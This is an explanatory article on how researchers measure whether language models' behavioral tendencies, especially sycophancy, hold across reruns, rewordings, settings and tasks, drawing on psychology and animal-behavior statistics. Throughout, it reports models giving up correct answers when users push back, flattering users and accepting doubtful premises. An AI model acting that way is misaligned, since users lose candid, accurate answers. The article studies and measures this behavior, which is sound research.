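# Measuring whether language models' behavioral tendencies hold across contexts

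## What a consistent behavioral tendency would be

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, take a piece of text called a prompt and write a continuation. People who work with them soon describe them in words for human character, such as "cautious" or "flattering". Researchers call the flattery sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or sparing their feelings at the expense of a correct or candid answer. Any such description includes a prediction that the model will behave the same way on occasions nobody has yet observed. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s over how to test such predictions about people, and zoologists have their own methods for animals. Researchers now apply methods from both fields to language models.

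Suppose that in a test, a model has the right answer but gives in when a user insists on a wrong opinion. Such reversals under pressure are common. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which simply asking "are you sure?" led models to change 46% of their classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. But the test result alone cannot show whether the model would give in again with another user, on another subject, or while doing a different job.

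A behavioral tendency, or disposition, is a leaning toward one kind of behavior that an observer infers from what a model does. Context is everything that varies around the behavior, such as the wording, the setting, the earlier conversation and the task. Evidence for a tendency can come from behavioral measures, which score what the model chooses, writes or does, or from self-reports, which are the model's answers to questions about itself, usually questionnaire ratings. Researchers dispute whether self-reports predict behavior, so a claim about behavior needs behavioral measures.

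Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, require that a trait recur across tasks and distinguish one model from another. Giving in to users, for example, would not meet the second requirement if every model did it equally often, because it would then describe language models in general rather than any particular model.

### Four changes of context

The smallest change in context is running the same prompt again. Models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) measured this variation with repeated personality questionnaires. The variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) was 1.4 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness on one questionnaire and 14.6 for Llama 3.1 8B's neuroticism on another. The scales differ,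 so these numbers do not allow a clean comparison of the models, but they do suggest that one run is a poor basis for describing a model.

A prompt can be reworded without changing its substance. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, earlier researchers found that measured sycophancy shifts substantially when the user's input is a question rather than an assertion. Gringras found a similar effect in safety tests, where switching between multiple-choice and open-ended phrasing changed scores by 5 to 20 percentage points.

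The same choice can appear in different settings or conversations. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, before moral choices. When one option was clearly right, unpleasant anecdotes reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, would choose it by more than 30% on average. For GPT-4.1, the only large model of the four studied, the shifts on two of the three test sets were too small to distinguish from chance.

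The largest change in context is a different task. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three published tests, all labeled sycophancy. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. A test by Perez and colleagues measures agreement with the user's opinions on philosophy, politics and language technology. ELEPHANT scores open-ended advice on whether the model soothes the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. A model could do badly on any one of these tests and well on the others.

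Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the next, because each holds fixed something that the next one varies. A model that always picks the option labeled "A" gives the same answer on every rerun, but the apparent tendency disappears when someone swaps the labels. A model may also defend its answers in a quiz however the questions are phrased, yet still yield to a user who has spent ten messages describing a bad week.

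People show the same gap. Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology* describes the 1928 study by Hartshorne and May that began the debate. They gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, apparently without risk of discovery. The correlations between the different measures of dishonesty ranged from about 0 to 0.31. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means that one measure doesn't help predict the other.) Half a century later, Mischel and Peake studied students' friendliness and conscientiousness. They found that behavior was stable when the same or a similar situation recurred, but showed little consistency across different situations.

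Gordon Allport objected in 1937 that Hartshorne and May had assumed in their 1928 study that lying and stealing express one trait. A child with plenty of pocket money may lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal, and this behavior is not erratic. The same objection applies to language models. If two sycophancy tests correlate weakly, the models may have no lasting tendency, or the researcher may have given one name to two separate tendencies. Repeating each test separately helps to decide between these explanations. If models differ reliably within each test but rank differently on the two, the second explanation is better.

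### The same level or the same rank

"Consistent" can mean that a model shows a behavior to the same degree in every context, or only that it keeps its rank among other models even if the degree changes. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* (W. W. Norton) illustrates the difference with talkativeness. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest at the party will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue.

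Sycophancy scores from *SWAY* (2026) show both happening in language models. The scores below come from posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Higher scores mean more sycophancy. The two columns use different grammatical forms of the user's input, both at a moderate degree of commitment.

| Model | Plain statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.676 | 0.518 |
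| Llama | 0.637 | 0.309 |
| Gemma | 0.419 | 0.279 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.212 | 0.012 |
| Claude Opus | 0.208 | 0.129 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.199 | 0.039 |

All six models' sycophancy scores fall when the statement becomes a question, and Llama's drops by half. The top three models keep their order. The three Claude models change order, but their scores were nearly equal to begin with, so this matters little. Other wordings change the ranking more. At the highest degree of commitment, Claude Opus's score rises from 0.217 for a plain statement to 0.505 for an imperative, while Gemma's falls from 0.545 to 0.492, making Opus the more sycophantic of the two.

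Which kind of consistency matters depends on the use. Somebody choosing between two models mainly needs their ranking to stay the same across contexts. A company that has promised customers a low rate of wrong answers needs the rate itself to stay low, because a model can keep a good rank while every model gets worse. Rank consistency also has a weakness, as Krahe points out, because it is a property of the whole group. If two of four individuals change sharply between situations and the other two do not, the order may change a lot, and the low agreement between rankings will make all four look inconsistent.

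### Repeatability

To find out whether one cricket is bolder than another, zoologists have to observe each cricket several times. They usually summarize the results as repeatability, which is the share of all variation in a behavior that comes from lasting differences between individuals.

R = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

For example, *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* measured the shyness of wild crickets in the laboratory. The variance between crickets was 0.30, and the remaining variance, between trials of the same cricket, was 0.90. This gives R = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90) = 0.25, which means that differences between crickets accounted for a quarter of the variation.

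In studies of language models, each model takes the place of a cricket. A researcher might run twenty models through fifty conversations in which the user is wrong, and score how far each model yields in each conversation. The variance between models reflects how much their average scores differ, and the variance within models reflects how much each model's scores vary around its own average. At R = 0, each model's scores vary as much as those of the whole group, so knowing which model is answering does not help predict the score. At R = 1, each model gets the same score in every conversation, and the scores differ between models. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues explain in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation* that R is also the expected correlation between two observations of the same individual, which is why the statistic is more generally called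 the intraclass correlation (ICC).

R measures relative consistency, which can mislead. If all twenty models give in between 95 and 97 times in a hundred, R will be close to zero because the models hardly differ, even though each model's behavior is easy to predict. Nakagawa and colleagues warn that published values are also hard to compare because researchers disagree about which sources of variation belong in the denominator. *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* surveyed 430 researchers and found discrepancies in how they interpret repeatability.

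### Yardsticks from animals and people

For animals, the usual reference point is an average repeatability of 0.37, from a 2009 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) by Bell, Hankison and Laskowski that covered 759 estimates from 98 species. According to Nakagawa and colleagues, individual values typically range from near zero to about 0.8.

The human figure, a correlation of about 0.3, has a more contentious history. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that correlations between a personality trait and a behavior, or between behavior in one situation and in another, seldom exceed 0.30. Richard Nisbett later raised that limit to 0.40. Many readers concluded that situations govern what people do and that traits hardly matter. According to W. W. Norton's chapter, however, predictions based on a correlation of 0.40 are right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Situations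 also don't predict behavior any better than traits do. When Funder and Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on obedience, helping and attitude change to the same scale, the effects of the situation were roughly 0.4, and a later review put the typical effect in social psychology at 0.21. This rebuttal seems sound, since low correlations for traits would show that situations matter more only if situations predicted behavior better.

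The 0.37 and the 0.3 can't be compared directly, because repeatability is already a share of variance, while a correlation between a trait score and a behavior has to be squared to give one. Squaring 0.3 gives 0.09. Studies that calculate variance shares for people directly report higher figures. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found that differences between people accounted for 31% to 55% of the variation in daily behaviors. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) found a share of 26% to 28% for psychological profiles that a language model scored from people's Reddit posts, using three posts per person, each from a different forum. Their two scoring methods barely agreed on individual traits (the average correlation was 0.06), so measurement error may account for part of the remaining variation.

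Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 how much such figures depend on the number of observations. As Krahe reports, Epstein had people record their emotions daily for a month. For pleasant emotions, one day's record correlated 0.36 with the next day's. The average over all odd days correlated 0.88 with the average over all even days. A bad night or a piece of good news sways a single day, and over two weeks such accidents largely cancel out. A formula that Spearman and Brown published in 1910 predicts the gain. If single observations correlate at r, averages over k observations should correlate at

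kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.36 and k = 15, this gives 0.89, almost exactly what Epstein found. Averaging raised the correlation, but the people had not become any steadier, and a forecast for one particular day was as uncertain as before. Even after averaging, the least stable person's records correlated at 0.13, compared with 0.95 for the most stable person's.

Averaging reduces only the kind of variation it averages over. Mischel and Peake held that averaging makes behavior look more stable over time but not much more consistent across situations, though others who reanalyzed their data found substantially higher consistency. Running a language model a thousand times on one prompt gives a very precise estimate of how often a behavior occurs on that prompt, but no information about how often it occurs on a different one.

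These yardsticks apply only loosely to models, partly because repeating a test means something different for them. An animal ages, eats and learns between trials, whereas a model can start every conversation from an identical state. If random word choice is turned off, the model will give nearly the same answer each time. An R of 0.37 would therefore be poor for reruns of one prompt but might be respectable across unrelated tasks.

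A zoologist usually samples members of one species, but a set of language models may contain five versions of one company's product, or a mixture of new systems and small old ones. This choice changes R even when no model behaves differently. For example, adding one extreme model to nineteen similar ones raises R by increasing the variance between models. Differences between models may also come from habits of answering, such as a tendency to say "yes". *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair, 2026) separates these habits from dispositions that depend on what the question is about.

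Finally, a high enough R in the laboratory does not guarantee that behavior will be consistent outside it. The crickets' behavior was about as repeatable as animal behavior usually is, with R between 0.25 and 0.32 for shyness, exploration and activity, but their behavior in captivity predicted only some of their behavior in the wild.

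## Setting up a test and calculating consistency

To calculate how consistently cautious a model is, researchers first have to score its caution. This takes several decisions, and any of them can change which models look consistent.

### Choosing a behavior and a task

A good starting point is a behavior an observer could count, such as how often a model abandons an answer after a user objects. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) advises researchers to name the measure after that behavior and not after a human trait. Conscientiousness in people, for example, involves effort and self-discipline, but a test of a language model might record only how neatly it organizes its responses. The prompt also must not ask for the behavior. If a researcher asks a model to describe how a highly conscientious person would plan a week, the reply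 mainly shows how well the model follows instructions.

The behavior can come from a laboratory task, a written scenario or a record of real work. Laboratory tasks, which psychologists and economists developed for people, yield a number and let the researcher change one thing at a time. But many appear in textbooks and papers that models have trained on, so a model may repeat the published result.

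Written scenarios can come closer to actual use, but changing one detail can imply that others have changed too. Lin cites this problem, which Gui and Toubia identified. When a prompt gives a product's price as $8 instead of $5, a model may respond as if the whole market has changed, including competitors' prices, even though the researcher altered only one price. It helps to say in the prompt that everything else has stayed the same.

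Records of real work are the most direct evidence of what a model does in use, but researchers don't control what users ask for. If one model gets mostly programming questions and another gets requests for personal advice, a difference in how often they agree with users may come from the users. Simulated users give researchers more control, but they don't always follow their instructions. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tested voice agents on 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight, with software playing the caller. Automatic checks rejected 12% of the conversations with four of the systems, almost always because the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions. Without those checks, the caller's errors would have looked like inconsistency in the agent.

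A test of consistency should usually start with a task or scenario, because models' scores can be compared only if the models faced the same choices. Researchers can then check work records to see whether the tendency carries over.

### The standard tasks

Psychologists use the Columbia Card Task to measure risk-taking. The player turns over cards from a set of 32 lying face down. Each good card wins points, while a bad card loses points and ends the game. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) described the game to models in a short prompt that included the number of good and bad cards. The model replied with the number of cards it would turn over, from 0 to 32. A higher number counts as more risk-taking.

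This score reflects both appetite for risk and arithmetic skill, because the prompt also included an instruction to maximize points. If 31 cards win 10 points each and one loses 250, turning over six or seven cards gives the highest average winnings. A model that chooses 20 may lean toward risk, or it may have miscalculated. One check is to change the size of the loss. A model that takes the payoffs into account should turn over fewer cards when the loss is larger, whatever its appetite for risk.

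The balloon task spreads the risk over a series of decisions. Each pump of an imaginary balloon adds to the reward, but any pump may burst it and wipe out the winnings. The player can stop and collect at any time, and more pumps mean more risk-taking. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, gave this task to models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found that they either never took a risk or always risked everything. Scores like these are easy to reproduce, but they may only mean that the models had not understood the game.

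Sycophancy tests often follow Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. In the version by Han and colleagues, a model answers "yes" or "no" to a moral dilemma. It then gets the same dilemma with a user saying that the opposite answer is more ethical. The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switches. Because the dilemmas have no agreed answer, the score reflects only deference to the user, not errors.

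A changed answer shows that the user's opinion influenced the model only if the model would otherwise have repeated itself. A model that answers "yes" at random 60% of the time, regardless of the user's opinion, will still switch answers on 48% of dilemmas. Researchers can correct for this by also asking each question twice without a user opinion and subtracting the rate of switching they find.

Three games from economics measure generosity and cooperation:

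- In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The score is the share given away.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. The score is how often the player cooperates.
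- In the public goods game, several players each decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. The organizer multiplies the pot and divides it equally. With four players and a doubled pot, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, so the group gains and the contributor loses. The score is the share contributed.

Allport's objection about lying and stealing applies to these games too. A model could be generous in the dictator game and still defect in the prisoner's dilemma because it expects the other player to defect.

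### Scoring the answers

A forced choice, such as "yes" or "no", is easy to score without a judge. It can also produce response bias, a tendency to choose one option regardless of the question, and it can make caution look like inability. Lin describes a test by Strachan and colleagues about characters who make tactless remarks. GPT-4 failed when asked whether the speaker knew something, but succeeded when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. The model had followed the story but did not give a definite answer without near certainty.

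Free text shows such hedging, as well as refusals and compromises, and it resembles ordinary use. But it has to be judged, and human judges are slow and expensive when there are thousands of responses. Model judges are fast, but their judgments can differ from people's and from each other's.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters by having three models judge whether 141 responses to safety-test prompts were acceptable. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. A study that relies on one model judge should therefore have a second one rescore at least a sample of the responses.

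Model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and their ratings were closer to one another than to human experts' ratings. People should therefore score a sample too. A model should also not judge models from its own family. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) excluded all such ratings from its analysis.

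### Fixing the model and counting observations

Researchers need to record the exact model version and the date, because a name such as "GPT-4" can refer to different versions over time. Lin cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 performed very differently on several tests. Researchers also have to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A company's own system prompt is the right choice for testing its product, while a nearly empty one gives more information about the underlying model. Han and colleagues used three plain prompts: an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions".

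Another setting, the temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, which hides how close the decision was. A model that gives "yes" a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% will both answer "yes" every time. But Lin warns that answers can vary even at zero, because of rounding in the computation or because the provider has updated the model without notice.

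Each measurement should normally begin in a new conversation, because earlier text in a conversation affects how a model responds. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) measured behavior once in the same conversation as a questionnaire and once in a separate one. The two sets of scores matched almost perfectly for implicit bias (unstated associations with social groups), partly for honesty, and not at all for sycophancy.

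The number of runs needed depends on how much the answers vary. Lin suggests between 5 and 100, or continuing until the average is precise enough, for example to within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Estimating a rate takes more runs. If a model gives in to users 30% of the time, a sample of 20 conversations will usually show a rate between 10% and 50%. With 200 conversations, the range narrows to about 24% to 36%. A single run is risky even when testing competence. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, the share of scenarios that the median system handled accurately in at least one of several attempts was 44 percentage points higher than the share it handled accurately in all of them.

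To support a claim about sycophancy in general, a test also needs several phrasings of each question and a range of contexts in which users might expect agreement. The variance calculations below show one way to divide the budget among them.

### Three versions of the intraclass correlation

Suppose a researcher has measured how often three models give in to users in three contexts. The numbers are invented, and all are percentages.

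| Model | Quiz | Essay feedback | Personal advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Average | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

All three models give in more often over personal advice than in a quiz, and by the same amount, so the gaps between the models are the same in both contexts. Whether this counts as consistent depends on which version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) is used. All three versions below use mean squares, which are sums of squared distances divided by the number of values free to vary.

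1. **Between models (M).** The model averages lie 10 below, exactly at and 10 above the overall average of 40. The squared distances add up to 200. Multiplying by three contexts gives 600, and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of models) gives M = 300.
2. **Between contexts (C).** The context averages lie 20 below, at and 20 above 40. The squares add up to 800. Multiplying by three models and dividing by 2 gives C = 1,200.
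3. **Residual (E).** Model A averages 10 points below the overall figure, and the quiz averages 20 points below it, so the prediction for A in the quiz is 40 − 10 − 20 = 10. That is exactly A's score. The other eight predictions are exact too, so E = 0.
4. **Within models (W).** Each model's scores lie 20 below, at and 20 above its own average. The squares add up to 800 per model and 2,400 in all. Dividing by 6 (two for each model) gives W = 400.

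Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the formulas for n individuals (here models) and k measurements of each (here contexts):

Consistency ICC = (M − E) / (M + (k − 1)E) = 300 / 300 = 1.0

Absolute-agreement ICC = (M − E) / (M + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(C − E)) = 300 / 1,500 = 0.2

One-way ICC = (M − W) / (M + (k − 1)W) = −100 / 1,100 = −0.09

The consistency ICC measures whether the differences between models stay the same when the context changes, and in this table they stay exactly the same. The absolute-agreement ICC measures whether a model's score in one context can be used in place of its score in another. Here it can't, because a model that gives in 10% of the time in a quiz gives in 50% of the time over personal advice.

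The one-way ICC suits repeated runs that don't correspond from one row to the next. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses it for a model that answers survey questions as a series of described characters, three times each. The first run for one character has no particular connection to the first run for another. In the sycophancy table, by contrast, each column is a specific context that raises or lowers every score in it. The one-way formula counts these shared shifts as variation within models, and here they outweigh the differences between models. The resulting ICC is negative, which makes no sense as a share of variance.

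Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating the one-way, absolute-agreement and consistency ICCs. If all three are nearly equal, the contexts do not shift the scores much. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, the contexts do shift the scores, and the researcher should report those two and discard the one-way ICC.

Now reverse the first row, so that model A gives in most often in the quiz.

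| Model | Quiz | Essay feedback | Personal advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Average | 33.3 | 40 | 46.7 | 40 |

The model averages are the same as before, so M is still 300 and a leaderboard of averages would not change. But the predictions are now inaccurate. For model A in the quiz, the predicted score is 40 − 10 − 6.7 = 23.3, while the actual score is 50. The squared errors over the whole table add up to 2,133, and dividing by 4 gives E = 533.

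Consistency ICC = (300 − 533) / (300 + 2 × 533) = −0.17

The models now react to the contexts in opposite ways, which is a model-by-context interaction. The absolute-agreement ICC also falls below zero, to −0.24. An estimate below zero means the data show no lasting differences between models. The one-way ICC stays at −0.09, because reversing a row leaves the spread within it unchanged. The one-way ICC therefore cannot distinguish a table in which the models keep their order perfectly from one in which the order breaks down.

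Papers often label their ICCs as poor, good or excellent. Badawi and colleagues follow a common scale on which values below 0.50 are poor and values of 0.90 or above are excellent. The average repeatability of animal behavior, 0.37, would be poor on this scale. The scale comes from work on measurement reliability, where most variation is unwanted, so it is a harsh standard for behavior in different situations.

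The meaning of an ICC also depends on which individuals it compares. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774 for AI agents on a test called GAIA, but the individuals are the test questions. A high value means that an agent reliably succeeds on some questions and fails on others. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), the individuals are the items or traits of a questionnaire that each model took five times. A high ICC there means that a model's profile of high and low scores repeats. Neither result shows that models differ from one another.

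### Agreement between rankings

Kendall's W uses only the order of the models. The researcher ranks n models in each of m contexts and adds up each model's ranks. S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean.

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

In the first table, the models rank in the same order in every context. The rank totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S = 18 and W = 1. After the reversal, model A ranks highest in the quiz and lowest in the other two contexts. The totals become 5, 5 and 8, so S = 6 and W = 0.33.

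With m contexts, random rankings produce a W of 1/m on average. This chance level is 0.5 with two contexts, 0.33 with three, and 0.1 with ten. A W of 0.33 from three contexts is therefore no better than chance, though it may look like modest agreement. Two studies with different numbers of contexts can report the same W for very different amounts of agreement.

W is useful when the scores have different units, such as cards turned over in one task and dollars given away in another. But when two models next to each other in the ranking swap places, W falls by the same amount whether their scores are nearly identical or far apart. The ICC reflects the size of the gaps, so reporting both is helpful when the units allow it.

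### Models that behave alike

Repeatability can be very low when models hardly differ from one another, even if each model is easy to predict. In two invented groups of models, each model's sycophancy rate varies slightly between contexts, with a variance of 4. Nearly every score is within 4 percentage points of that model's own average, so all the models are equally easy to predict. In the first group, the models' averages differ widely, with a variance of 100, and repeatability is 100 / (100 + 4) = 0.96. In the second group, the averages are almost the same, with a variance of 0.25, and repeatability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 4) = 0.06.

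In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) trace a long-standing confusion in psychology to this arithmetic. Experimenters call an effect reliable when nearly everyone shows it, whereas researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable when it ranks people in the same order each time. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a word such as "red" printed in blue, and the conflict slows almost everyone down. A project that repeated the experiment in many laboratories found the effect every time. Yet according to *Reliability and statistical power*, the size of a person's slowdown on one occasion is often a poor predictor of its size on the next.

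A low ICC can occur either when models are unpredictable or when they all behave in the same predictable way, and for a safety test these are opposite results. A report should therefore also give each model's average score and the spread of its scores. Mustahsan and colleagues similarly recommend that agent evaluations report accuracy and the variance between runs alongside the ICC.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

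The mean squares also give variance components, which estimate how much each source contributes to the variation. In the first table, the component for models is (M − E)/k = 100, the component for contexts is (C − E)/n = 400, and the residual component is 0. Of the two main ICCs, absolute agreement is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and consistency, which leaves out the context component, is 100 / 100 = 1.

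After the reversal, the variance estimates for models and for contexts both fall below zero. Researchers usually treat such values as zero, which leaves only the residual of 533. With one score per cell, the residual combines interaction (models reacting differently to contexts) with chance variation between runs. Repeated runs separate the two. If each percentage in the table came from 100 conversations, chance would account for a variance of about 21 and interaction for the remaining 512 or so, and Model A's reversal would be a real feature of its behavior.

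Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests, extends this method to any number of sources, such as judges, wordings and test questions. It also predicts how well a larger or differently arranged study would work. For ranking models by their average scores over a set of contexts, the expected consistency is

models / (models + interaction / contexts + runs / (contexts × runs per context))

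where "models", "interaction" and "runs" stand for the three variance components. Shifts that all models share drop out, provided that every model faces the same contexts. Suppose a pilot study puts the components at 100 for models, 200 for interaction and 400 for runs.

| Contexts | Runs per context | Total runs per model | Expected consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.33 |
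| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.93 |

A ranking based on a hundred runs in one context still depends heavily on which context was chosen. Spreading the same hundred runs over ten contexts gives a fairly reliable ranking, provided the contexts all draw out the same behavior and are a fair sample of those the claim covers.

Messing applied this kind of planning to the safety test described above. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the expected error of the average by 49%, but required nine times as many scores. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, and required 120 times as many scores as the original setup. The best plan depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most. Researchers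 can run a small pilot study to find the largest source of variance.

### Too few models, or too many relatives

Repeatability concerns differences between models, so the number of models limits how precisely anyone can estimate it. Running each model a thousand more times makes its scores more precise but doesn't remove this limit. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only, and suggests using about 20 models for stable estimates of variance.

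The perfect consistency in the first table is weaker evidence than it looks, because three models can rank in the same order by chance. If the rankings were random, this would happen one time in six with two contexts and one time in 36 with three. Estimates from larger samples can still be imprecise. Badawi and colleagues calculated ICCs from nine models and estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the models. The widest 95% interval spanned 0.79, on a scale where 0 is no consistency and 1 is perfect consistency.

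Including related models in a sample weakens the evidence further. Of the 12 models whose behavior Han and colleagues tested, four were versions of Llama and four of Qwen. If the versions within a family behave alike, the sample contains fewer than 12 independent cases, and a high ICC may reflect a difference between two companies' training methods. Models from different companies may also have much in common. In the study of mathematics lessons, Hardy and Kim compared the models' ratings with how much the students later learned. The choice of model and prompt together reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share their mistakes because they trained on similar text.

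Models from the same family can still behave differently, however. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B and its chat version performed equally well on the balloon task but took opposite approaches to risk. Counting a whole family as one model would have hidden this difference. They used a multilevel regression, a statistical model that groups the versions of each base model together, to estimate differences both within and between families. If there are too few families for that, a researcher can recalculate the ICC with one family left out at a time. If the ICC drops sharply without the Llama models, the original result depended mostly on them.

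## Repeating and rewording the same questions

When psychologists give someone the same test twice, the person may remember the questions or be in a different mood. Neither problem arises with a language model that starts each run in a new conversation, because nothing carries over from the previous run. Its answers still differ between runs because of randomness in word choice, the way the provider's computers process requests, and changes to the model itself.

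### Why answers change between runs

A model normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it has calculated, and one early draw can affect everything that follows. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that, given the same message, might ask a question in one run, check the account in another and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. An agent's surroundings can also change between runs, such as when a database it consults gains new entries.

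At temperature zero the model makes no random draws, but its answers can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the provider's servers are. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which it adds up long lists of numbers. The order matters because computers round. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

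Such small errors change an answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The errors therefore mostly affect questions on which the model had no strong leaning. Still, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the effect can be large enough to invalidate a benchmark that ignores it.

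Providers also change models without changing their names. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model. The results suggest that undisclosed changes are widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

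Runs on a single day measure something different from runs spread over months. To tell a real change from noise, Kaplan first does a null test, which compares two sets of runs from the same unchanged model. A later difference counts as a change only if it is clearly larger than the difference between those two sets. Chen and colleagues found that answers from unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed from their earlier answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively.

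### Why temperature zero makes agreement look high

Temperature zero also inflates agreement between runs, because it hides how close a decision was. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55%, two runs with ordinary sampling will agree 50.5% of the time, barely more than two coin flips would, while two runs at temperature zero will agree almost perfectly. The ICC rises too, because when there is almost no variation within models, even trivial differences between them can bring it close to 1.

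A hundred reruns at temperature zero therefore provide little more information than one. The setting is still useful when researchers change something else, such as the order of the questions, because nearly all the variation then comes from that change.

### Question order, wording and reasoning

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) used temperature zero in this way. Its test, PERSIST, collected more than 2 million responses from 25 open models, which anyone can download, with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models rated 71 statements from two personality questionnaires, such as "is talkative" and "worries a lot", on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers put the statements in 250 different orders and, in a separate test, reworded each statement 100 times.

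Changing only the order shifted the scores. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations (a typical distance from the average) above 0.3 points. For a single statement, a model that answered "4" in nine orders out of ten and "5" in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3.

The models received the statements one at a time, with their earlier answers still in the conversation, so reordering the statements changed what came before each one. When Tosato and colleagues removed the earlier turns, the 19 models below 50 billion parameters became much steadier, while the four larger models became less steady. Perhaps the larger models used their earlier answers as a guide to later ones, while earlier answers interfered with the smaller models' responses.

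Rewording the statements produced more variation than reordering them in the four larger models, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Answers were similarly variable on questionnaires adapted to language models, in which "is depressed, blue" became "focuses on negative aspects", so the problem was not simply that the original questionnaires were written for people.

Asking a model to reason step by step generally made its answers more variable. This comparison used a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at zero, and it also included Claude models. The researchers suggest that a model finds different justifications in different runs and so gives different ratings. Several models were more certain of each rating after reasoning, even though their ratings varied more between runs, so a model's confidence in one run is poor evidence that it would give the same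 answer in the next.

The evidence from Tosato and colleagues does not support their conclusion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behavior. A spread of 0.3 points is modest on a five-point scale, and the study measured variation within each model but did not compare it with the differences between models. People's ratings also vary, although *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* found that models' scores varied more than people's when both repeated a test.

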